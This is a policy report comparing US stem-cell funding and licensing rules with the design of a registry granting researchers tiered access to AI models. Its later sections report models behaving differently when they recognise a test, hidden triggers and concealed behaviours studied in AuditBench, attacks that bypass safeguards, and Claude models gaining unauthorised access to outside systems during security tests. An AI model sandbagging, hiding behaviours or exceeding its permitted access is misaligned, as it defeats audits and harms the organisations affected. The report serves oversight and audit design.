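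The ban on paying donors is a partial answer too, because it removes a couple's financial motive to donate but does not apply to the laboratory that makes the line. Commenters pointed out that the laboratory might profit, and the NIH answered that the Guidelines do not cover the distribution of cells. According to the 2011 appeals ruling, most suppliers are research universities that charge a small fee, so the profit on an ordinary order is probably modest, though patents and commercial treatments could be worth far more.

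Under the Bush policy, NIH also gave some suppliers grants to turn their eligible lines into well-tested stock that they could ship, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The number of lines that federally funded scientists could buy rose from one or two in spring 2002 to 12 by September 2003. The grants did not pay for derivation and could not encourage new lines while the cut-off lasted, but they gave public money to laboratories that had destroyed embryos, for work on the resulting cells.

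The *Sherley* plaintiffs raised the related case of a scientist who derives a line with private money and then wins a federal grant to study it. The court declined to decide that case. Such a scientist can hardly claim to have had no part in the derivation. The case is realistic, since laboratories such as George Daley's in Boston both made lines and put them on the registry. The distinction between use and derivation determines which costs taxpayers pay, but it is less convincing as a way of separating the people who use embryonic stem cells from the people who destroy embryos.

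### Work on other money, and how to keep it separate

Federal funding rules did not stop private donors, companies or states from paying to derive cell lines or to do research on any line. The NIH confirmed in its answers to questions that states could fund work on ineligible lines unless Congress passed a law against it. California became an important source of such money through a ballot measure, Proposition 71.

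Universities were nervous about accepting federal money for stem-cell research because the ban covered indirect support as well as direct grants. Brickley (2002), in *US stem cell rules clarified*, reports that lawyers had feared an institution could lose all its federal funding if government money supported research on an ineligible line, even indirectly. In March 2002, the NIH eased this fear by posting guidance that careful bookkeeping was enough to comply. A scientist with NIH grants could even derive new lines in the same university laboratory, as long as non-federal money covered every cost of that work.

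Suppose a laboratory has an NIH grant to study a listed line and a private gift to derive a new one. A technician who works on both must divide her hours between the two projects, and the NIH grant cannot pay for the hours she spends on derivation. The same rule applies to equipment, supplies for growing the cells, and travel to conferences to present the work.

Overheads are harder to divide. Universities charge federal grants a share of the cost of buildings and administration, so an unrelated cancer grant might help pay to heat the room where another researcher derives stem cells. To prevent this, a university has to exclude the costs of the ineligible work when it calculates those charges.

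The University of Michigan's *Guidance for Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells Ineligible for Federal Funding* (2010) shows how much administration this involves. Researchers list the building and room numbers, any federally funded equipment in the room, and the share of each person's time that NIH money supports. Before work starts, staff tag every piece of lab equipment that will touch living or frozen cells. Equipment the university bought with federal money can be used for ineligible research once its book value reaches zero, which takes ten years for an incubator or a microscope and eight for a camera.

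A grantee who breaks the rules may have to repay the cost. The NIH can also demand extra reports, withhold money, or end the grant, and the government can bar a person or an institution from all federal funding. That last penalty gives a university with hundreds of federal grants a strong reason to make sure each laboratory follows the rules.

### Experiments the NIH will not fund with any line

The NIH does not fund some experiments even if the line is on the registry and the accounts are in order. It does not pay for putting human stem cells into early primate embryos, or for breeding animals whose eggs or sperm may come from human cells. Its current grant terms extend the ban on mixed embryos to all vertebrates, up to gastrulation, when an embryo's cells form layers.

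These limits also apply to reprogrammed adult cells, which do not come from embryos. The limits therefore address what an experiment might create, such as an animal that produces human eggs or sperm, and not how the cells were derived.

### The local oversight committees

The funding rule left a large gap in oversight. Scientists who used private or state money did not have to satisfy the NIH. The usual university review boards often had no role either, because they protect living, identifiable people and generally have no authority over cells that nobody can trace to a donor.

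In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published guidelines for human embryonic stem-cell research, however it was funded. They recommended that each institution set up an embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committee that included scientists, experts in law and ethics, and people from outside the profession. The committee would review projects and keep a register of the institution's stem-cell research and of the cell lines its scientists had made or imported.

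The guidelines matched the amount of review to the experiment. A scientist who wanted to study an existing line in a dish had to notify the committee and document where the cells came from. Deriving a new line, or putting human stem cells into an animal, needed a fuller review. The Academies advised against a few experiments altogether, such as growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. They also opposed putting human stem cells into early primate embryos, which the NIH later refused to fund.

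When the NIH took on a larger role in 2009, the committees lost only some of their purpose. The National Academies (2010) noted in their updated guidelines that derivation would still need oversight from elsewhere, because federal money could not pay for it. Universities also gave the committees practical work. At Michigan, the local committee's approval for research on an ineligible line depends on space and equipment being arranged before the work starts. Committees from the University of California's Irvine and San Diego campuses commented on the rules of the state's stem-cell funding agency (CIRM, 2009).

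ESCRO committees come closer than the NIH registry to doing what an AI registry would have to do, because they review a particular scientist's plans. A local committee can also inspect the laboratory and talk to the people who work there, which a national panel would find difficult. But the committee belongs to the institution that wants the research to go ahead. The 2005 guidelines had no legal force of their own, so where no state law or funder required a committee, a university could decide how strict to be.

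## How the funding rule and suppliers' terms shaped stem-cell research

Scientists with NIH grants had to get eligible cells from the cells' owners, who set the price and terms. Under the Bush policy, many listed lines never went on sale, and one supplier, WiCell in Wisconsin, owned the two that most laboratories wanted.

### Lines on the list and lines for sale

According to *And then there were two* (Scott, McCormick and Owen-Smith, 2009), the NIH first put the number of eligible lines at 78, then lowered it to 64 and finally to 21. The national stem-cell bank, which opened in 2005 to distribute the eligible lines, never offered more than 18 of them, and it reached that number only in early 2009, as the policy was ending.

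Many suppliers had no cells ready to ship. Starting in 2002, the NIH gave four suppliers with 17 lines between them about $3.5 million over two years to help prepare their stock. In September 2003, however, NIH-funded researchers could still order only 12 lines.

The quality of the cells was another worry. Laboratories had grown most of the eligible lines on mouse cells, and *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) notes that the resulting contamination left few of the lines suitable for treating patients. The problem seems to have been solvable. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* (Schuldt, Guhr and colleagues, 2013) reports that the first cells of embryonic origin that doctors transplanted into a patient came from H1, one of the oldest lines on the list.

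### The Wisconsin patents

James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin made the first five lines, including H1 and H9. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF), which manages the university's patents, owned the rights to his discovery. California Healthline's *Stem Cell Agency Faces New Licensing Rules* explains that the patents covered the cells and the method of isolating them. So a scientist who bought a line from another supplier, or made a new one, could still need WARF's permission to work with it.

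The patents came from Thomson's earlier research on monkey cells, which the government had funded, so the government had some rights to use the patented inventions. Thomson derived the human lines with private money alone, so the government had no claim to them. They belonged outright to WiCell, a non-profit arm of WARF.

### What a laboratory agreed to

On 5 September 2001, less than four weeks after the President's speech, WiCell reached an agreement with the US Public Health Service, the part of the health department that includes the NIH. Their *Memorandum of understanding* (2001) gave government scientists free use of the patents for research and let them order cells for a handling fee that the parties did not expect to exceed $5,000. Other suppliers charged similar amounts, such as the $6,000 a sample that Cellartis, a Swedish company, asked for.

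A scientist who wanted WiCell's cells signed a short material transfer agreement, a contract that limits how a laboratory may use research material from a supplier. The cells remained WiCell's property. The scientist could use them only for teaching and non-commercial research, and could not pass them to another laboratory without written consent. The scientist also agreed not to mix the cells with an intact embryo, place them in a uterus, or try to make a whole embryo from them. Each year the scientist had to certify in writing that the laboratory was complying. After a serious breach, WiCell could require the laboratory to return or destroy the cells.

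Two of the terms look more troublesome than the fee. The first required scientists to tell WiCell the title of their planned research, supposedly to help the two sides find chances to collaborate. But WiCell had scientists of its own, and it also learned what other laboratories were working on. The second excluded projects whose sponsor would gain rights to the results, unless the sponsor had a separate agreement with WiCell. Company money was one of the few alternatives to an NIH grant, so this clause made it harder for scientists to get around the federal rule.

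In return, scientists got some protections. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *WiCell signs stem cell research agreement* (2001) reported that NIH scientists could publish freely and that the NIH would own any inventions they made. Universities and other non-profit institutions with NIH grants could get the same terms by signing their own agreements with WiCell. The memorandum also limited WiCell's competitors. They could supply government researchers without paying for a patent licence, but only if their terms were no more onerous than WiCell's and they claimed no rights over the buyer's discoveries.

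It is uncertain how much the paperwork slowed research. Geoff Lomax, an official at California's stem-cell agency, asked scientists the agency funded about this. Jeanne Loring of the Scripps Research Institute reported no trouble getting lines from collaborators around the world. Steve Peckman of the University of California, Los Angeles, however, gave examples of delays over transfer agreements.

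### How the terms loosened

WARF relaxed its policy in January 2007, after critics had challenged its patents. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *WARF eases stem cell license fees* reports that companies could now sponsor research at a university without a licence, even if they gained rights to the results. WARF also allowed California's agency to give out grants without buying a licence. Until then, state-funded research could avoid the NIH's conditions but was still restricted by WARF's patents.

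WiCell and the Public Health Service's *Amended and Restated Memorandum of Understanding* (February 2008) dropped the clause on sponsors' rights but kept the $5,000 ceiling. Laboratories could now share cells with each other, provided the recipient first signed WiCell's contract and the sender did not ask for royalties or a stake in any invention. The sender also had to warn the recipient that the cells had not come directly from WiCell, because a line can change if a laboratory handles it badly.

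By then most buyers could pay much less. In 2005 the NIH had awarded WiCell $16.1 million over four years to run the National Stem Cell Bank, which was to gather the eligible lines in one place, check their quality and cut the cost to researchers. WisBusiness' *National Stem Cell Bank Spins Out First Private Sector Work* reported that the price of a line would fall from $5,000 to $500.

The bank relied on voluntary donations and controlled the use of its cells only through the transfer agreement, according to *Law, Ethics, Religion, and Clinical Translation in the 21st Century*, an interview with the bank's director, Derek Hei. Wahlberg (2008) reported that by September 2008 the bank had collected 18 of the 21 lines and was hoping for two more from Cellartis. Its NIH contract was due to end the following autumn, and Hei was unsure what would happen to the bank after that.

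### American research after 2001

The bank and the new terms came several years after the funding rule, and critics feared that American scientists had already fallen behind. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 1,392 papers in a search covering November 1998 to the end of 2004, but only 132 reported experiments with human embryonic stem cells or the derivation of new lines. Of the 108 papers they classified from 2002 to 2004, American teams wrote 32, foreign teams 53 and international collaborations 23.

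American scientists did not seem to be avoiding the field. Of the 50 institutions that published their first such paper in 2004, 21 were in the United States. The American papers tended to appear in more influential journals. The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison with another field, so it cannot show whether 32 papers out of 108 was unusually low.

Furman and colleagues compared research on human embryonic stem cells with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the Bush policy affected only stem-cell research. The researchers took 16 important stem-cell papers from an NIH report of June 2001, and 51 papers on RNA interference, and counted how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited each set in later work, assuming that citations show where scientists are building on a discovery.

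Their method, difference-in-differences, measures how American citations changed relative to foreign ones in each field, and then compares the two changes. If foreign citations to both sets of papers doubled, and American citations to the RNA papers doubled too, then American citations to the stem-cell papers would also be expected to double. A rise of only 18 per cent would leave them 41 per cent below the expected level, because 1.18 is 59 per cent of 2.

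The estimated shortfall was 41 per cent for 2002 to 2007, and the overall range was 35 to 40 per cent. The gap was about 51 per cent in 2001 and 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003. It then narrowed to 29 per cent for 2004 to 2007, and in 2007 alone it was no longer statistically detectable.

The top 25 American research universities had an average shortfall of about 33 per cent and had almost fully recovered by the end of the period. Other American institutions had a shortfall of 46 per cent and recovered only in part. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001.

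Two other studies found little or no lasting damage. *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research* (Löser, Schirm and colleagues, 2010) checked 989 experimental papers published by the end of 2008. American groups had produced 41 per cent of them, and their share had stayed close to 40 per cent for six years. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers up to 2010. American scientists contributed 34 per cent of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and more than their 29 per cent share of other stem-cell research.

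These results conflict less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2 per cent of their total, so even a severe American shortfall in those years would barely affect an average that runs to 2010. They do report a brief lag in the early 2000s. The studies also count different things. Löser and colleagues object that Levine (2008) counted every article that cited Thomson's first paper, including some that reported no new experiments. The same objection applies to the citations that Furman and colleagues used, although their study started from a longer list of papers and is therefore less likely to miss relevant work.

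The early shortfall was therefore probably real, but brief and small in absolute terms. The rule had a clearer effect on derivation, the activity it was meant to discourage. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014), cited by Vakili and colleagues, found that American scientists did worse in derivation than in the rest of the field. The difference was about 6 per cent, and derivation accounted for less than a tenth of all papers.

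### Money without the NIH's conditions

Scientists at wealthy universities could look for private donors. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, which had received about $50 million in donations by 2006. It kept its work on human embryonic stem cells in separate premises. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding for the field roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001. The NIH spent about $24 million on the field in 2005.

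State governments followed, and California spent by far the most. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research and created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine to award the money. The institute existed partly so that scientists could make and use lines ineligible for federal grants. Lawsuits delayed its funding until 2006.

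Vakili and colleagues compared states that funded the research with states that did not. The number of papers grew at similar rates in both groups until about 2007. After that it rose steeply in California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had started funding in 2005 or 2006, and fell in the states without funding. California accounted for 30 per cent of American publications. Vakili and colleagues concede that states may have chosen to fund research because they already had strong laboratories, but that would not easily explain why the groups diverged when they did.

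State grants cannot have started the national recovery, which Furman and colleagues date to 2004, because no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Private gifts and foreign partners are more likely causes. Almost 30 per cent of the American papers in Vakili and colleagues' study had a foreign co-author. Americans worked with scientists in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with scientists in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields Vakili and colleagues examined.

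### Explaining the shortfall

The early shortfall probably came too soon for the funding rule to have caused it. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a rule announced in August 2001 could hardly have halved American output that same year.

Uncertainty about future policy fits that first year better. The NIH had invited grant applications in 2000 and planned to review them in March 2001, but the new administration put them on hold. Scientists choosing a project then did not know whether federal money would ever arrive. Furman and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of this uncertainty from that of the rule.

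The rule is also hard to treat as a cut, because the NIH had funded none of this research under President Clinton and the Bush policy increased funding from zero. American scientists did worse than their earlier record would predict, even though that record dated from a time without federal grants. The rule may have disappointed scientists who had expected more under the guidelines of 2000, but the study does not compare it with unrestricted funding, because the United States had never had that.

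Patents probably explain less of the fall in American scientists' output. WARF held them only in the United States, so they could have put Americans at a disadvantage. But the patents were already a burden before 2001, and the September agreement gave scientists better terms at about the time their output fell. The recovery also began about three years before WARF relaxed its licensing.

The growth of research in other countries is a stronger rival explanation. Comparing stem cells with RNA interference controls for the general spread of science around the world, but not for some countries' specific investment in stem cells. Israel and Singapore each produced 4 per cent of the embryonic stem-cell papers in Vakili and colleagues' count but only 1 per cent of those on RNA interference, while South Korea produced 5 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. American policy may have encouraged this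 investment. Scientists and officials in China, India and Brazil told one interviewer that American reluctance gave them a real chance in the field.

American output may have slipped again later. *The race is on*, a study of papers from 2008 to 2010, found that publication by American authors slowed compared with other countries and then declined in the final year. The Bush rule ended in March 2009, so it is unlikely to be the only cause.

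Uncertainty seems to be the best explanation for the decline in 2001, and the funding rule and foreign competition together for the next two years. Universities that could easily raise private money recovered faster, which is the best evidence that the rule itself mattered.

### Why most scientists used the same two lines

Scott and colleagues examined the orders that WiCell and the national bank filled between March 1999 and December 2008. Of 1,217 requests, 941 (77 per cent) were for H1 or H9. Only one other line passed 100 requests, and nine of the available lines had fewer than ten each.

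They suspected that the funding rule had made scientists cautious, and pointed to Harvard's lines, which federal grants could not support. Harvard had offered 17 lines since 2004, and the two most popular accounted for only a quarter of the 946 shipments. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because Harvard made those lines available at about the same time, so none had a long head start.

Scott and colleagues also reported that 83 per cent of 534 publications used H9. Löser and colleagues found it in only 37 per cent of papers worldwide and 53 per cent of American ones. They attributed the difference to their more complete data, and said it was unclear which papers Scott's study had covered.

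If the American funding rule had caused the concentration, the concentration should have been weaker in countries with permissive policies. The table combines Löser and colleagues' figures up to 2008 with Vakili and colleagues' classification of national policies.

| Country | Papers using at least one WiCell line | National policy |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 100% | Restrictive |
| Canada | 90% | Permissive |
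| United States | 75% | Federal funding limits |
| United Kingdom | 74.5% | Permissive |
| Israel | 64.8% | Permissive |
| Japan | 16.7% | Restrictive |
| Sweden | 4.8% | Permissive |
| South Korea | 3.3% | Permissive |
| Australia | 1.8% | Permissive |

A country's policy does not predict which stem-cell lines its scientists used. Sweden, South Korea and Australia had their own lines when the field was starting, and their scientists used those. British and Canadian scientists needed cells before local lines were available, so they may have started with WiCell's and stayed with them.

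Schuldt and colleagues tested whether a head start could be enough to produce the concentration. In their model, each new study uses two lines. For each of the two there is a 15 per cent chance that the scientists introduce a new line. Otherwise they choose an existing one, with a probability that depends on its past use:

chance of choosing a line = past uses of that line ÷ past uses of all lines

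Suppose scientists have used stem-cell lines 100 times in all, and 40 of those uses were of H9. The next time someone picks an existing line, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will pick H9. Each time a scientist chooses H9, the next is more likely to choose it too. This resembles the way laboratories prefer cells that are already in their freezers and have years of published data.

The team ran the simulation 1,000 times, and the results closely matched 2,338 real papers published up to 2011, although the model included nothing about funding or law. This shows that the rule was not needed to produce the concentration, though it may still have had some influence. The researchers chose the 15 per cent figure because it fitted the data, and they acknowledge that other models might fit as well.

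California's grants provided a more direct test because they could pay for research on any line. Of 185 papers that the state's institute helped to fund between 2008 and 2011, 171 used lines from the old federal list. Schuldt and colleagues concluded that scientists were firmly attached to the early lines, whoever funded their work.

By their own numbers, federal money still seems to have made some difference. The NIH had also supported 110 of the 185 studies, and only two of those (2 per cent) avoided the old lines completely, compared with 12 of the 75 studies without NIH support (16 per cent). But scientists who wanted to use newer lines may simply not have applied to the NIH.

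Researchers also relied heavily on a few sources of reprogrammed adult cells, to which the Bush rule did not apply. Three laboratories reported the first lines of these cells in 2007. Of 201 later papers that used existing lines of known origin, more than half used cells from those three laboratories.

### Consequences for an AI registry

The designers of an AI registry should expect researchers to concentrate on the first models it covers, because every published study makes the next one on the same model easier. Scott and colleagues point out that a few well-understood lines gave stem-cell scientists a common reference for checking results, and a few well-studied models could do the same for safety researchers. But H9 was still useful more than a decade after Thomson derived it, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months. Much of the safety research could end up being about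 a model that hardly anyone uses. Scott and colleagues wanted the NIH to create incentives for using a wider range of lines, and an AI funder could similarly pay researchers to repeat important studies on newer models.

The agreement with WiCell is probably the most useful part to copy. The government negotiated a price ceiling and freedom to publish, and any non-profit institution with an NIH grant could then ask for the same terms. If a registry approved researchers but didn't negotiate terms, each researcher would have to bargain alone with a much larger company. However, the government was in a stronger position with WiCell because it had paid for some of the research behind the patents. It would have no comparable claim on a model that a company had trained with its own money.

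Conditions on public grants would also push some AI research towards private funding, and the best-connected universities would switch most easily. But stem-cell donors could pay a laboratory to make a new line, whereas donors to AI safety research cannot make a company give access to its model. A researcher who turned down public money to avoid the registry would have to accept whatever terms the company offered, or use an open-weight model that might be several months behind the restricted ones.

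## Levels of access to a model and the risk each brings

A laboratory that ordered the stem-cell line H9 received living cells, and only a contract limited how it used them. An AI company can keep a model on its own servers and let a researcher send queries, look at some of the model's internal numbers or retrain a private version there. An AI registry could therefore approve people for a limited kind of access, which the company would enforce through its servers.

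Four tiers cover most of what safety researchers ask for:

- Tier 1: ordinary queries to the model in the form that its regular users get.
- Tier 2: queries to a version with fewer safeguards, or with its raw reasoning shown.
- Tier 3: fine-tuning the model and reading its internal numbers, both through an interface that the company controls.
- Tier 4: direct work on the weights.

The tiers measure how much access a researcher has to a model, not how dangerous the model is. Someone who can only query Claude Mythos Preview could do more harm than someone with a full copy of a weak model, so an approval would have to specify both a model and a tier.

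Much of the later work on grading access builds on *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which Bucknall and Trager published in October 2023. They classified the access used in 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 15 papers that tested models' abilities or safety, five relied entirely on a company's programming interface. None of the 19 papers on making models behave as intended, or the 25 on how models work inside, relied entirely on one. Those researchers used open-weight models or models their own employer had built. Seven of the people interviewed, all at universities, said access could decide whether a project went ahead.

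### Tier 1: ordinary queries

A Tier 1 researcher sends prompts and receives the model's answers, usually through a programming interface that can handle thousands of automated queries. In one typical study, the researcher writes dangerous requests and similar-sounding harmless ones, sends each several times, and counts how often the model refuses. The counts show whether the safeguards block dangerous requests and whether they also obstruct legitimate work.

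If a researcher picks 1,000 dangerous requests at random from a much larger collection and the model refuses them all, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the collection. But an attacker does not pick requests at random, and will keep rewording a request until something works. The test also cannot show what the model could do if it stopped refusing.

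Even this shallow access carries some risk. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the think tank RUSI. A researcher might also discover wording that defeats the model's safeguards, which would help criminals if it leaked.

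A restricted model's answers may themselves be dangerous, and anyone who obtains an approved user's login can get them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a small group was using Claude Mythos Preview without permission.

### Tier 2: fewer safeguards and raw reasoning

Tier 2 researchers also send prompts, but to a version of the model that ordinary users do not get. It might be a helpful-only version, a version with the filters on prompts and answers switched off, or a snapshot from partway through training. Researchers may also see the raw reasoning that many models write out before they answer, while ordinary users may get only a summary.

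A model's raw reasoning can help explain a low test score. If a model does badly on a set of hacking exercises, the score does not show whether it lacked the skill, declined to use it, or held back because it recognised a test. The reasoning sometimes shows which, for instance when the model writes that the task looks artificial and that a high score might have consequences. Charnock and colleagues count this among the main benefits of seeing the reasoning.

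A researcher who finds a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning has learned something important, but finding none does not show that the model had no such plan. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that when people ask language models to explain their decisions, the explanations tend not to match how the models reached them.

Tier 2 answers are more dangerous than Tier 1 answers if they leak, because they are unfiltered. The model can also cause harm even when every researcher is honest. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the models had deliberately been run without cyber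 safeguards, and that a third party's misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Checking the testers' characters would not have prevented this, so a panel that approves Tier 2 access would need to examine the computers on which the model will run its tasks as well as the researcher who sets those tasks.

### Tier 3: fine-tuning and internal readings

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. At Tier 3, the researcher uploads the examples, the company's servers train a private copy of the model on them, and the researcher queries that copy. The altered weights stay with the company.

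Researchers can use further training to uncover a hidden ability. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, but after a researcher trains it on a few dozen worked solutions, it solves 60 per cent of new exercises. The model probably already had most of the skill, since a few dozen examples are unlikely to teach it. The same jump after thousands of examples would be harder to interpret, because the training itself might have taught the skill.

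The other half of Tier 3 is reading the numbers inside the model. The researcher sends a prompt and gets back activations from a chosen part of the network, or the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues describe how an auditor might use activations to check whether a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only look for examples of pandering, but one with access to activations can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The test is not conclusive, since the information might be present in a form too complicated for the classifier to detect, but it is better evidence than failing to find examples of pandering.

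The researcher does not always have to see the activations, because the company's servers could run the classifier and return only its score. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much secrecy this would preserve. One thought that researchers could map some of a model's internal structure without learning the exact numbers. Another thought that any such service would reveal a lot about the model's design, including how many layers it has and how large they are.

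Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, as it did with Llama 2, so a researcher with Tier 3 access may be able to make a Tier 2 model without asking for one. Internal readings could reveal how a model is built. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can deduce details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words.

It is also hard to specify in advance which readings are safe to share. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but that someone might be able to reconstruct the weights from the products of weights and activations. They suggest letting a company object to a particular request and having a third party settle the dispute. An AI registry's review panel could settle these disputes if it included people who understood the mathematics.

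### Tier 4: direct work on the weights

A Tier 4 researcher can run any program on the model, look at any number in it and change any part. The researcher may have a copy of the weights at a university or work on the company's copy at its premises. The two arrangements allow much the same science but carry very different risks.

Tier 4 suits researchers who want to find the part of a model that causes a behaviour. Suppose a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test. A researcher can run one such prompt and one that looks like ordinary use, copy a single component's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the better behaviour appears there too. Repeating this for thousands of components can show which ones contribute to the behaviour. Researchers choose each experiment based on earlier results, so it is difficult to support this work through a fixed menu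 of permitted requests. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that for this sort of study "you'd need everything", but thought an interface might be enough one day.

Complete access to the weights does not answer every question. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that a trained model does not reveal its developers' intentions or how carefully they worked. A researcher who wants to know whether a company ignored a warning needs the company's documents.

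The main risk at Tier 4 is that the weights will leak, which can happen even when recipients are approved. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

### How the tiers compare with published scales

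In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities, usually before its release. The levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the current best practice, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as more experimental.

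| Tier | Nearest access level | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of AL1 | Query the model |
| 2 | The rest of AL1 | Query helpful-only versions and training snapshots, switch off filters, read raw reasoning |
| 3 | AL2, and much of AL3 | Fine-tune on chosen data and see word probabilities (AL2); see activations and write custom training rules (AL3) |
| 4 | Beyond what AL3 requires | Work directly on the weights |

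The match at the top is loose because a company could in principle provide AL3, which is full access to a model's internal workings, without letting the weights leave its servers. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could clearly provide AL2. As far as they knew, outside evaluators had not yet tried access as deep as AL3 on a closed model.

Hurel and colleagues borrowed the same three labels but defined them differently. They include the model's weights in AL3 and put raw reasoning in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning in AL1. Two evaluators who both report AL2 access could therefore have different access. A registry would do better to list the permitted actions in each approval than to rely on a label.

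Charnock and colleagues also treat access to the model as only one of three dimensions. Another is information, which covers the training data, how the company has set up the model for use, its internal test results and its safeguards. At the lowest level of disclosure, a company might say only which topics it excluded from the training data, and at the highest it would hand over full reports of its own tests.

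The third dimension is time. According to Charnock and colleagues, under the Code of Practice at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With less than about three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

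More access of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. For example, access to a model's word probabilities gives evaluators more precise results from fewer queries, which can save some time. But a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave may be almost impossible to find with queries alone, even for an evaluator who has read all the training data.

Academic researchers need access to a model to continue after the company releases a new one. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted old versions to stay available so that other people could repeat their experiments. An approval that lasted for 20 working days, or ended when the company retired the model, would not allow a long series of comparable studies like the one scientists built up on the H9 stem-cell line.

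### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues make the best-known case that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so a tester who finds no fault cannot prove that none exists. With access to the internals, the tester can search more efficiently by calculating which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer. Researchers used this method on open-weight models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights had not been published. Internal access also allows the tests for hidden abilities and pandering described above.

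*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a more favourable view of queries. It compares querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. A crash test shows how a particular car behaves, which its blueprints cannot do. Testers can also use the same query procedure on models with quite different designs, and it reveals few trade secrets. The paper concludes that a meaningful audit requires at least query access, but says auditors often need more.

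A model that can recognise a test may behave differently once the test is over. The paper's argument that the results of query-based audits are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice therefore no longer holds up.

The best recent evidence on the question comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated each version with various tools and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

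With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and none of them used the model's internals. Each had a second AI model write a wide variety of prompts, which the tool then used in an unusual way, such as by writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Tools that read or altered the internals helped with some versions of the model but not others, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

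This is good evidence that auditors can achieve a lot with Tier 2 access, since the winning tools need more control than an ordinary chat window gives. It is weaker evidence against Tier 3. The researchers had planted the hidden behaviours, which might make them easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. The best tools lost most of their advantage on the versions hardest to audit. The agent also often failed to use what a tool had found, so a more skilful investigator might learn more from the internal readings.

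The two sides are closer than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind of access allows. An auditor could use every listed technique that involves the model itself through an interface that allows any analysis but doesn't let the auditor copy the model. Their argument therefore strongly supports Tier 3 but gives little support to sending out copies.

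### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues set out the risks more systematically. They ran three workshops in late 2025, drew on 39 experts, and produced a matrix rating types of access against types of security risk. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps significantly, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for the three types of access closest to the four tiers.

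| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
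| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after approval ends | Medium | Not rated | High |

In the matrix, the power to change a model ranks as the most dangerous type of access overall, because someone with it can remove the safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Queries are among the least dangerous, but still carry a high risk of bypassing safeguards. The matrix also covers access to training data, test results and the company's computing equipment. Test results rate high for accidental exposure, since a report on a model's weaknesses can help an attacker.

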